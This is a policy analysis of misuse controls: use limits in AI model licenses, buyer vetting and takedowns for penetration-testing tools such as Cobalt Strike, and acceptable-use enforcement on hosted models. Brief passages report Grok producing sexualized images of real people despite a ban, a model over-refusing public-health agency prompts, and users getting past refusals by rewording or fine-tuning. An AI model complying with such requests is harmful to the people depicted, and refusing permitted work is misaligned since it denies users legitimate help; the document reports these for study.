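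When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang note that Meta has few ways of enforcing its rules, because anyone can obtain the models. A Meta executive also played down the danger, pointing out that the researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogues, which is tiny by the field's standards. Soon afterward, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes*, Meta updated its policy, which had originally prohibited military use. The update opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors but did not restrict the PLA any further.

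The researchers named Llama in a published paper. People who fear a penalty usually hide what they have done, so the researchers either didn't know about the ban or didn't expect it to have consequences. An army is among the most determined users a developer will face, and a clause that fails to stop one may still deter a drone company with a legal department. Meta could also cite the clause when it disowned the work, which was useful to the company whether or not the clause prevented any misuse.

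These cases prove that people break use limits, sometimes on a large scale and in public. They can't show how often, because a company that reads the license and drops a project leaves nothing for a reporter or researcher to find.

### The case for dropping use limits

Open-source advocates object to use limits because they believe people should be free to run software for any purpose, study it, share it, and share modified versions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not approve licenses that discriminate against particular fields of work. Chae and colleagues point out that developers therefore can't use a standard license such as MIT or Apache to forbid certain uses.

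A practical reason for the principle is that a modern application may contain hundreds of components. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, the developer would have to follow every list and resolve every conflict between them. McDuff and colleagues support use limits but acknowledge that a developer who uses a component under the GPL, a popular copyleft license, may be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL license.

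Some of the strongest complaints are about commercial restrictions that have little to do with harassment or malware. In a letter to the European Commission, the Open Source Initiative (2025) accused a handful of large companies of calling their AI open source while using license terms to hold back competitors. Its example was Meta, which prohibited people from training other AI systems with Llama and required the most successful businesses built on it to negotiate a special license. OpenRAIL licenses contain no such restrictions, so this complaint does not apply to them.

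In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) explain why they released their family of Japanese language models under Apache 2.0, without use limits. They argue that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its license, while people who mean to comply have to work out whether broad or ambiguous prohibitions apply to them. Some of those trying to comply may abandon research or projects that would have benefited society. A use limit could therefore restrict responsible users a good deal without preventing much misuse. Liu and colleagues still list responsibilities that users should accept, such as respecting human rights and checking the model's output, but do not make them conditions of the license.

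Their argument is persuasive about determined and law-abiding users, but it leaves out careless and wavering ones, who are the most likely to respond to a rule. The advice that Liu and colleagues give outside the license could reach those users just as well, though, and a sentence on the download page would probably reach more of them than a clause in an attachment. To justify a use limit, a developer would have to show that a binding rule does more than the same rule stated as advice.

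Other leading developers have moved toward licenses without use limits. DeepSeek released its V3 model under a license with use limits, then released R1, the model that made the company famous in early 2025, under the MIT license. McDuff and colleagues interpret such changes as a sign that developers care about how people use their models but are unsure about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. Google had a separate list of prohibited uses for its Gemma models, but in 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) calls the change a significant step for models that people had already downloaded more than 400 million times.

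| Developer | Models | License | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama | Meta's own | A policy that is part of the license |
| Google | Gemma, before version 4 | Google's own terms | A separate policy |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the license |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | A policy that the model pages don't mention |
| DeepSeek | V3, as first released | DeepSeek's own | A list attached to the license |
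| DeepSeek | R1 | MIT | None in the license |
| LLM-jp | LLM-jp-4 | Apache 2.0 | Responsibilities described outside the license |

Alibaba's usage policy is potentially one of the most important in the field, because Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined. But someone who downloads a Qwen model sees an Apache license that already grants broad permission, and no link to the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the license would often override such a policy. In practice, the policy is probably just advice that few users see.

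A permissive label can also hide limits that still apply. DeepSeek made smaller versions of its models by training other companies' models on DeepSeek's output. According to Chae and colleagues, these versions are subject to both the MIT license and the terms of the original model. If that model came from Meta, a user who reads only the MIT license could break Meta's rules without knowing that Meta was involved.

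### How the EU treats use limits

The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to think about which restrictions they include in a license, because it exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of its duties. These providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models.

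The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain which licenses qualify. A license doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a special agreement once a service has a certain number of users. Llama's terms set such a threshold at 700 million users, so they don't qualify, regardless of which uses they forbid.

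The Commission treats limits meant to prevent harm more leniently. It says a license must generally permit use for any purpose, but allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly single out particular users. Developers may also take reasonable steps to verify who their users are.

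A license could probably ban making malware or sexual images of real people without their consent and still qualify for the exemption. Banning disparagement of others might disqualify it, because disparagement is hard to treat as an objective criterion and a rude film review hardly poses a grave risk. A short list of narrowly defined forbidden uses would improve a developer's chances of getting the exemption and help users who are trying to comply.

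The EU has not required developers of open models to prohibit any uses. The March 2025 draft of its code of practice for AI companies made acceptable-use policies optional and exempted open-source models from having to prohibit certain uses. The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* welcomed the change as removing a serious barrier to open-source development in Europe.

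### What use limits may do for lawful organizations

Supporters of use limits can accept that criminals and armies ignore them, but argue that most organizations are neither, and that law-abiding companies can learn from a license what the developer considers unacceptable. An engineer who is uneasy about a project can show the clause to a manager, and a company's lawyers have a reason to ask questions before a product goes on sale. Buyers can also consider the license when choosing a model. McDuff and colleagues mention that PEReN, a French government center that advises regulators, prefers models that are very open but whose license "does not allow unethical usage".

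The LLM-jp-4 team, which rejected use limits for its own models, is a good example of an organization changing what it did because of a license. Liu and colleagues wanted to train on FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages. Its creators had used Llama 3 to help choose the pages, and the Llama license has rules about naming models built with its output and about services with very large numbers of users. To avoid any doubt, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the collection. They had a Qwen model grade 450,000 pages for educational value, trained a smaller model on the grades, and ran that model on all 24.5 billion documents in the larger collection. The last step took 128 powerful processors about a day and a half.

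The team did this because of a license two steps removed from its own work, with no sign that Meta had complained or even knew. Careful organizations evidently read terms and sometimes go to considerable expense to respect them. But the rules Liu and colleagues were avoiding protected Meta's brand and business, and they were specific enough for a lawyer to apply, unlike a ban on disparaging people. A clause against misuse might have a similar effect on a company about to build something harmful but legal, such as a tool for predicting which asylum seekers will commit crimes, but there is no comparably detailed account of a company abandoning such a product because of a model's license.

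## Vetting buyers of penetration-testing tools

Unlike most developers of downloadable AI models, who let anyone take a copy, several companies that sell penetration-testing tools vet buyers and build copy protection into their programs. The maker of Cobalt Strike has also spent years shutting down servers that run unauthorized copies.

Most of these tools let a tester who has broken into a client's network control its machines from outside and find out how much damage a real intruder could do. Criminals want the same control. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, writes that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". A harmless version would be useless to testers, so the company mainly tries to control who has Cobalt Strike.

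### Free tools and the limits of export screening

Anyone can download Metasploit or Sliver, two popular free tools, without giving a name. Their licenses were not meant to stop misuse. Metasploit's main framework has a BSD license (Recorded Future, *2025 Year in Review*, 2026), which requires little more than credit and disclaims liability. Sliver, from the security company Bishop Fox, is released under the GPL, a copyleft license.

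Rapid7 offers the free Metasploit Framework and sells Metasploit Pro, which has more automation and better reporting. Rapid7's *Notice of U.S. Export Controls for Restricted Products* explains that, under US export rules, government users outside the United States and Canada need a US license to obtain Pro or a more limited version called Community. Rapid7 (2015) described new systems for processing license requests and warned that it might deny some from outside those two countries. This screening could keep a foreign government agency from getting the more convenient Pro version, but the agency could still download the free framework.

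### How Fortra checks its customers

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and Fortra, then called HelpSystems, bought it in 2020. Fortra sells it only to "responsible buyers", at a starting price of $3,540 per user for a year (*Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*). The company examines every order and trial request for signs of deception and considers whether the buyer's location and stated purpose make sense. It checks foreign buyers against US government lists of prohibited parties. Some customers must also sign a statement that explains the allowed uses in more detail. The trial version is worse at evading defenses.

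Customers must also promise in the license to use the software ethically. Fortra's general *Software License and Services Agreement* from November 2022 forbids them to interfere with an information system without authorization from its owner, operator or administrator. This rule is much clearer than BLOOM's ban on disparaging others, because a tester either has permission or doesn't. Customers also promise not to bypass the limits built into the software's key, and Fortra may audit their use once a year.

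Copy protection is separate from these promises. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* explains that the licensed program won't start without a valid authorization file, which expires with the license. A server already running when the file expires gets 14 more days. Since version 4.9, each file works with only one version of the program, so a file that leaks with one version can't unlock the next. Apart from updates, the program doesn't report back to Fortra. Testers have good reason to want this because they handle clients' secrets, but it means Fortra can't see what customers do with the program.

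Criminals got around the vetting by using older "cracked" copies of Cobalt Strike, altered to run without a license. The UK's National Crime Agency dates the trade in pirated copies to the mid-2010s. In November 2020 someone posted the source code of version 4.0 on GitHub. In *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*, Thomas links that leak to Cobalt Strike's wide adoption by ransomware groups and government hackers.

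### Brute Ratel and Shellter

Brute Ratel is a newer competitor whose developer, Chetan Nayak, also sold licenses only after vetting buyers. Some criminals reportedly got past the vetting by setting up sham American companies, although Nayak could revoke licenses when he found out. On September 13, 2022, someone uploaded a valid copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware and shares them with researchers. A Russian-speaking group removed the license check, so revoking a license could not disable the altered program, which spread through private chat groups to the main criminal forums.

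Testers use Shellter to get their other tools past antivirus software. Its maker, the Shellter Project, sells only to companies that pass its checks. The company released Shellter Elite 11.0 on April 16, 2025. Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* reports that criminals were using it by the end of that month to deliver programs that steal passwords. The evidence was license data left in the malware, and the license dates were consistent with all of the attacks coming from a single copy.

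The Shellter Project said that a company which had recently bought licenses had leaked its copy of the tool. SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* reported that someone had stolen the copy from the customer, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries* called the customer "malicious". Better vetting might have caught a criminal posing as a security company, but no background check can guarantee that an honest company will keep its copy secure.

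The vendor identified the customer from markings in the program, but it could do so only after Elastic had published its findings and supplied samples of the malware. It accused Elastic of withholding the findings for months. During that time, the customer would have received a new version that was better at avoiding detection if an unrelated problem had not delayed the release.

The Shellter Project also said that its vetting had "successfully prevented such incidents" since February 2023. This claim is hard to assess because outsiders discovered the 2025 case, and earlier leaks may have gone unnoticed.

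### Why one leak is enough

A vendor that vets well can still lose control of its product, because criminals need only one working copy. If each of *n* customers has the same chance *p* of leaking the program in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose *p* is half a percent, an invented figure. The chance of a leak in a given year is then about 22% with 50 customers and about 92% with 500. A vendor with 500 customers could halve the risk from each and still expect a leak within a year or two.

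This may be the best argument for the rules that MDSec, a British security company, set for selling its tool Nighthawk. In *Nighthawk* (2022), MDSec explains that it asks who ultimately owns each buyer, sells at least three licenses at a time, and refuses anyone outside a short list of countries. It had turned away many more buyers than it had accepted. Customers couldn't run a trial on their own machines, because trials had been a common source of leaks elsewhere. Each customer's build also contained hidden marks that identified the customer.

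MDSec had seen no abuse of Nighthawk at that point, though it conceded that people can crack any licensing system. Strict vetting and obscurity probably both helped. A product with few customers offers fewer copies to steal and attracts less interest from people who crack software. But the vetting policy also prevents honest users, such as freelance testers and bank security teams in Brazil or Kenya, from buying Nighthawk.

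| Tool | How people get it | What the controls were meant to stop | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit framework, Sliver | Free download | Nothing | Criminals can download them like anyone else |
| Cobalt Strike | Purchase after checks | Sales to criminals, unlicensed use | Criminals cracked and shared older versions |
| Brute Ratel | Purchase after checks | Sales to criminals, unlicensed use | Sham companies reportedly bought licenses, and criminals cracked a leaked copy |
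| Shellter Elite | Purchase after checks | Sales to criminals | A new customer's copy reached criminals within weeks |
| Nighthawk | Purchase after stricter checks | Sales to criminals, leaks from trials and small buyers | No abuse known to the maker in 2022 |

### The campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

An intruder can do little with a cracked copy without a control server, a computer on the internet used to send commands to the victim's machines. Anyone who knows what to look for can find these servers, and somebody has to host them, so they are the obvious place to disrupt intruders who never signed Fortra's license.

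In 2023 Fortra sued jointly with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which hospitals and other health companies use to share information about cyberattacks. According to SecurityWeek, the complaint linked the 16 unnamed defendants to ransomware groups such as Conti and LockBit. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* linked cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. The attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy.

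On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York granted the order the three organizations wanted. According to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023), they could seize domain names that criminals were using to store and share altered copies. They could also have US internet addresses taken down, including ones criminals set up later, without filing a new lawsuit each time. The order did not bind hosting companies in Europe and Latin America, so Microsoft planned to notify them and rely on their cooperation.

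The claims included copyright infringement of Fortra's and Microsoft's code. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove what each defendant had done to a hospital, because nobody had licensed the cracked copies for any purpose. The owner of a paid program can bring such a claim, but the developers of Sliver could hardly bring one against a criminal who runs an ordinary copy, because the GPL lets everyone copy and run it.

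Microsoft wrote in its announcement that it fully expected criminals to try again, and the campaign continued. In the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries. Police took down some servers themselves and sent notices to providers about others. By the end of the week, 593 of the addresses (86%) were offline. The operation followed more than two and a half years of work, during which private companies shared over 730 pieces of intelligence with investigators.

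In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% over two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between finding an unauthorized server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. The Record reported the figure of 80% in *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, and it has since become the usual evidence that the campaign worked.

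### Testing the 80% figure

Fortra published neither the number of copies it started with nor its method of counting, and it has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Its figure may still be right, but these problems make outside counts important. Three security companies have published counts, which don't agree very well with Fortra's or with each other.

Recorded Future, which searches the internet for control servers, found that Cobalt Strike accounted for about two-thirds of the servers it linked to such tools in 2024 and just over half in 2025. The company attributes this fall partly to the larger number of other tools it now tracks, and reports only a "slight decline" in detections of Cobalt Strike itself. In a hypothetical example, if a company detected 200 Cobalt Strike servers among 300 in one year and 190 among 360 in the next, Cobalt Strike's share would drop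 from 67% to 53%, although the number of its servers fell by only ten.

Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reports a larger fall, but its figures are contradictory. Its chapter on security tools lists 3,944 Cobalt Strike instances for 2025, compared with more than 6,000 servers the year before, which Bridewell calculates as a fall of at least 34.3%. Five pages earlier, the report gives a 2025 figure of more than 6,000 unique internet addresses for Cobalt Strike. If that is the right number to compare with the year before, there may have been no fall.

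The most likely explanation is that Bridewell counted in two different ways. It gives the 2024 total for all tools in "unique IPs" (internet addresses) and the 2025 total in "instances", and one instance may use several addresses over a year. If so, the 34.3% fall mostly reflects the change of unit. But Bridewell doesn't explain the difference, so the fall is weak evidence either way.

Neither company's comparison covers Fortra's period, early 2023 to early 2025. The number of copies could have fallen by 80% in those two years and then leveled off. An annual total of addresses can also mislead, because faster takedowns can raise it while making criminals' work much harder. A criminal who keeps one server all year counts once, but one who loses and replaces a server every two weeks could count 26 times.

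Scans from outside also find the servers of paying customers. If a scan finds 1,000 licensed servers and 1,000 criminal ones, an 80% fall in criminal use would reduce the total from 2,000 to 1,200, or only 40%. Even an expert may be unable to tell licensed servers from criminal ones. In 2022 the security company Proofpoint published an analysis of a campaign that used Nighthawk, and MDSec replied that the campaign belonged to a legitimate customer doing its job. Recorded Future assesses that most of the tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users.

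Real break-ins are a better measure for this purpose. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates intrusions for victims, records which malicious programs it finds. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the share of investigations that involved Beacon, the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on a victim's machine.

| Year | Share of investigations with Beacon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
| 2021 | 28% |
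| 2022 | 15% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2024 | 5% |
| 2025 | 2% |

The share fell by two-thirds from 2022 to 2024, the closest match to Fortra's two years. That is less than Fortra's 80% but fairly close to it, and by 2025 the share had fallen 87% since 2022. So Fortra is probably right that criminals were using Cobalt Strike much less, even if the exact figure is uncertain.

It is much less clear that the campaign caused the fall. The largest drop in the table, from 28% to 15%, came before the court order. If the share had kept falling by the same proportion each year after 2022, it would have reached 4.3% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, almost exactly what Mandiant observed. One year's change is weak evidence of a trend, and the decline might have stalled without the takedowns. But Mandiant's figures don't show the decline speeding up when the campaign began.

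The mix of cases also affects these percentages. In 2025 Mandiant handled many victims of a single extortion campaign that used other malware, which lowers the share of everything else. Cobalt Strike has not disappeared. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) ranks it as the second most common family among malware samples sent to the company for analysis in the first half of 2026. The company counted 52,567 different Cobalt Strike files, nearly as many as the 59,507 for AsyncRAT, the most common family. But it found only 1,250 different control-server configurations among the Cobalt Strike files, about 3% of AsyncRAT's 43,549, probably because people kept repackaging and resubmitting much the same thing.

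### Did criminals move to other tools?

Many security professionals expected pressure on Cobalt Strike to send criminals to Sliver, which is free and has no owner likely to sue them. Bridewell's percentages seem to support this. Sliver's share of the tools the company tracks rose from about 15% in 2024 to 23.2% in 2025, while Cobalt Strike's fell from 42% to 38.4%.

Bridewell's count of servers, however, fell from more than 15,000 in 2024 to 10,272 in 2025. The figures in the 2024 column below are Bridewell's percentages multiplied by 15,000, so the true numbers were somewhat higher.

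| Tool | 2024 (estimated) | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 6,300 | 3,944 | −37% |
| Sliver | 2,250 | 2,381 | +6% |
| Brute Ratel | 600 | 315 | −48% |
| All others | 5,850 | 3,632 | −38% |
| Total | 15,000 | 10,272 | −32% |

Sliver gained about 130 servers while Cobalt Strike lost more than 2,300. If the 2024 total was 16,000, Sliver didn't grow. Sliver's share rose mainly because the total shrank, and it would have reached 21.9% even if Sliver's server count had stayed at 2,250. In the displacement formula, *d* would be only about 0.06 even if every new Sliver server belonged to someone who had given up Cobalt Strike.

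That estimate is unreliable, though, because the counts for tools that nobody was taking down fell about as much as Cobalt Strike's did. Criminals may have become less active or better at hiding their servers, but it seems more likely that Bridewell changed what it counted. If that change cut every tool's count by a third, the 2,381 Sliver servers counted in 2025 would have been about 3,570 under the old method. Sliver's count would then have grown by more than half, and displacement could have been substantial.

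New detection rules cause the opposite problem. Bridewell began tracking AdaptixC2, another free tool, during 2025, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. AdaptixC2 made up 1.5% of the year's total, but from October to December Bridewell found more of it each month than of Brute Ratel. A criminal who switched from Cobalt Strike to AdaptixC2 in 2024 would have dropped out of the counts, then reappeared in 2025 as a new threat.

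In Recorded Future's figures, Sliver dropped out of the five most common tools in 2025, while the share of RedGuard, another tool, rose from about 2% to 5%. Recorded Future warns that comparisons between years are imperfect because it keeps adding detections. Another company ranks Sliver second and growing, so the two companies' methods evidently differ enough to hide a good deal of displacement, or to create the appearance of it.

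Mandiant's investigations avoid the problem of counting legitimate servers, and they show some sign that attackers have replaced Beacon with other tools. In 2025, Mandiant found AdaptixC2 in 5% of its ransomware cases, making it one of the three most common malicious programs in those cases. Bridewell has also seen ransomware groups use the tool, including Akira and BlackBasta. But only 13% of Mandiant's investigations involved ransomware, so the ransomware cases with AdaptixC2 made up less than 1% of the total. By comparison, Beacon's share had fallen by 26 percentage points since 2021.

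Most of the former users evidently didn't switch to AdaptixC2. Many may have turned to ordinary software. In ransomware cases, Mandiant found commercial and legitimate programs much more often than malware. The most common were a file-compression program and a tool that comes with Windows. Nobody vets the buyers of file-compression software, and it would be absurd to try. Determined users therefore probably switched to a variety of tools, and counts of penetration-testing tools would miss much of that change.

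### License text, buyer checks, copy protection and takedowns

The license is the easiest cause to rule out. Cobalt Strike's license terms applied throughout the years when criminals used it most, and criminals with cracked copies had never agreed to them. The terms do affect customers, since a tester who attacks a system without permission can lose an expensive tool as well as face prosecution, and Fortra can cite a rule when it refuses to renew. There is no public count of how often this happens. The legal basis for the takedowns was Fortra's ownership of the code, which would have been the same if the license had said nothing about ethics.

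Buyer checks probably stopped some purchases. Ransomware groups can easily afford a $3,540 Cobalt Strike license, yet they mostly used cracked copies. This suggests that buying a genuine copy was difficult or risky, although free copies would appeal to criminals anyway. The sham companies that sought Brute Ratel licenses are better evidence, because criminals would have had little reason to set them up if the checks were easy to pass without them. At the time, security products had become good at detecting Cobalt Strike, and no cracked copy of Brute Ratel was available. Once a cracked copy appeared, checking new buyers did much less to keep that version from criminals.

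Copy protection determines how old the criminals' copies are. Microsoft and Fortra call these copies "legacy" because criminals mostly had versions that customers had stopped using. Fortra has repeatedly changed the program to block the methods used to crack it, and began tying each authorization file to a single version during the two years covered by its 80% figure. An old copy still works, but antivirus companies have had years to learn to recognize it. Even protection that is eventually broken can help, because if it delays cracking by a year, it gives defenders a year to prepare.

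A fifth possible cause is that defenders got better at countering Cobalt Strike. Thomas wrote in 2022 that security products had focused on the tool so heavily that it had become less useful to attackers. Its popularity had made it worth that attention. This could explain the drop in Mandiant's figures between 2021 and 2022, which came before the court order and when no takedown campaign was under way.

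The takedowns interrupted people using cracked copies, and a criminal whose server disappears in the middle of an attack may lose access to the victim. But the criminal still has the program and can install it elsewhere, much as the operators of seized booters put their sites back up. Neither the police nor Fortra has said how many of the 593 addresses, or their owners, came back. The week of takedowns in June 2024 may have mattered less than the routine Fortra built around it, in which automated notices are repeated until a host acts. Having to replace a server every week or two is a continuing burden, but only for criminals who use Cobalt Strike.

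To separate these causes, researchers would need counts that distinguish cracked from licensed copies, old versions from new ones, and countries where hosts respond quickly from those where they don't. Fortra may well have most of this information. Researchers could also compare American hosting companies, which the court order covers, with Chinese ones, which it doesn't. Bridewell's figures allow a limited version of this comparison. China's share of Cobalt Strike servers fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, from about 45% to 42.3%, and America's rose from 17% to 18.9%. One would expect the opposite if the order were still driving servers out of the United States, but most of any such effect would have come in 2023, before these figures begin.

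### Should people publish attack tools?

Security researchers have argued for years about whether anyone should publish free penetration-testing tools. A developer who doesn't vet users gives the same program to students, hospital security teams and ransomware gangs, and can't take it back. Most of the twenty tools that Recorded Future detected most often in 2025 were fully or partly open source.

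People who publish free penetration-testing tools argue that defenders can't prepare for methods they have never seen. A small company may be unable to pay thousands of dollars a year for each tester, and students need tools to learn on. Publication also lets antivirus companies study the code. Recorded Future observes that open-source programs for remotely controlling victims' computers can be easier to detect for this reason, although criminals use them heavily because they are free.

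Critics reply that the benefits and harms fall on different people. A large bank can study new code and adjust its defenses within days, while a school or small clinic may never hear of it. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency said that illegal copies of Cobalt Strike had "helped lower the barrier of entry into cybercrime". His agency partly attributed this to the guides and training videos that come with the legal product. A free tool with good documentation should lower the barrier at least as much, and its users don't have to find a cracked copy.

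How much vetting reduces misuse depends largely on what criminals would do without the tool. A skilled group could write its own software, so a free tool saves it time but doesn't give it a new ability. People who couldn't have built anything comparable gain the most. They probably include some of the wavering users described earlier, such as a beginner who tries a downloaded tool on a school network because it is available.

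For years criminals preferred Cobalt Strike, a commercial product with buyer checks, to free alternatives such as Metasploit. This suggests that free publication is not the main thing that makes a tool popular with criminals, but it also shows that buyer checks didn't keep Cobalt Strike from them. They might have used it even more if it had been free, and comparing such different programs can't show whether they would have.

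The case against publishing is strongest for new ways of avoiding detection, which give attackers an advantage until defenders catch up. Commercial vendors worry about this too. MDSec complained that Proofpoint had described unpublished techniques from Nighthawk without contacting it first, and predicted that criminals would copy them. The Shellter Project complained that Elastic had withheld its findings for too long. Both complaints were self-interested, but both concerned timing, which a publisher can control. The developer of a free tool could release detection advice with it, and leave out or delay the features that mainly help it hide. Fortra similarly weakens the trial version of Cobalt Strike. A beginner can learn nearly everything from such a version, and a professional who needs more can go through a vendor's checks.

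### AI-driven testing tools

Free tools that let an AI model do the testing appeared in quick succession in 2025 and 2026. HexStrike AI, for example, connects language models to a large collection of existing security programs, and its project page has a notice that users should test only systems they have permission to test. The notice is like sqlmap's, but here the model chooses and runs the programs, so a user may never see the warnings those programs display.

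Unlike Metasploit, these tools need an AI model, and the provider of a hosted model can refuse to help. But the provider can't see whether a website's owner has agreed to a test, so it faces much the same problem as Fortra does when an unknown company places an order. Users can avoid this check entirely by connecting the tool to an open-weight model.

AI may also make vetting less effective by making substitutes easier to build. Recorded Future found that most criminal use of AI in the first half of 2026 still sped up familiar methods, but that models could make it easier for skilled people to develop attacks. It also cites a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face as showing that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses with little human help. Vetting buyers prevents the most harm when a tool is hard to replace. If a criminal can ask a model to write something nearly as good as Cobalt Strike,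 a vendor that turns the criminal away will prevent less harm than it would have in 2020, and preventing misuse will depend more on whether the model's provider notices the request.

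## Enforcing an acceptable-use policy on a hosted AI model

A company that hosts its own model can refuse a forbidden request and close the account that sent it. But to enforce a policy, it has to write the rule, train the model to refuse, detect violations, review them, warn or suspend the user, hear appeals, and keep banned people from returning. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, since the company can't review a violation it hasn't detected.

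### Writing the rule and training refusals

The 30 policies that Klyman compared date from April 2024, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The policies varied widely. Anthropic's listed 69 prohibited uses, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Explicit bans on misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 policies, on sexual material involving children in 21, and on weapons-related content in only seven. Klyman suggests that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm. That may be a little unfair, because all 30 policies prohibited illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material in most countries.

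Enforcement is likely to be weak for uses that few developers prohibit. Klyman notes that developers put less work into training models to refuse such uses, so there is also less data for building filters. Companies that resell access to other developers' models also have to enforce a different list of prohibited uses for each developer. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built tools to enforce each developer's rules.

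People can also get around refusals, sometimes just by rewording a request, and researchers have weakened them by retraining hosted models through the provider's own service.

Models also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A small charity that advises drug users on avoiding overdoses is less likely to get that kind of help and may stop using the model.

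### Grok: a written ban and a technical restriction

xAI's policy for its chatbot Grok already forbade pornographic depictions of real people when, in late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied, and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including some that appeared to show children.

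X first responded in early January by warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Users kept generating the images. On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it announced that it had blocked that account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

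Reuters reporters later found that the public account was no longer producing such images in large numbers, but the separate Grok chatbot still produced sexualized images for 45 of their 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. It sometimes did so after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent.

The written ban was in force throughout, so it can't explain why the public images became rarer. The technical restriction is a much better explanation, especially because the problem continued in the chatbot. But other things changed at the same time. Regulators had opened investigations, and the requirement to pay reduced the number of people who could make images and tied each of them to a payment method.

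The ban might have had more effect if Grok had refused requests that violated it. A user unsure about making such a request could see the chatbot publicly post images that digitally undressed strangers, thousands of times a day, and reasonably conclude that xAI didn't mind.

### Detecting and reviewing violations

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways of finding violations, automated detection and user reports. User reports help when other people see the output, as they did with Grok. They are much less useful when someone plans a fraud in a private conversation, because only the fraudster could report it.

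Automated detection works best when it has something specific to look for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier, a program trained to recognize abuse images that nobody has cataloged. Fraud has no such fingerprint, since a novelist and a scammer might both ask for a message from a grandson who has lost his phone, and the provider has to guess which of them is asking.

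Violations are also rare compared with ordinary use, so most of the conversations that even an accurate detector flags can be harmless. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, and one in a thousand breaks a rule. Its detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Each day it will flag 9,000 violations and 99,900 harmless conversations. If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban about 11 innocent people for every violator.

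Human review can correct these mistakes, but in this example the company would need about 360 people, each reading 300 conversations a day. It could instead use a stricter detector that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000. About five in six flags would then be correct, but if the detector caught only half of all violations, it would miss 5,000 a day. Closer monitoring might catch more of them, but it would reduce the privacy of everyone who uses the service.

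### What companies disclose

Companies say little about how well they enforce these policies. Klyman cites a 2024 survey in which ten of 14 developers disclosed some general information about enforcement. Eight said whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven said whether they gave users a reason for them. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

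*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of that survey, scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Some of the fall may come from changes in the questions, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share.

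On the Index, a company can earn one point for explaining how it enforces its policy and another for publishing enforcement statistics, such as the number of people it bans. The statistics question is new. It and a question about regional differences replaced separate questions about whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

When a company confirms a violation, it can warn the user, restrict the account, or close it. China's 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to take such steps against illegal use. Klyman found no similar enforcement duty in the EU's AI Act or in the voluntary commitments American companies had made to their government.

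Closing an account doesn't suit every violation. Many policies forbid content that encourages self-harm, and a ban is reasonable for someone who spreads it online but not for a person in despair who turns to the chatbot for help.

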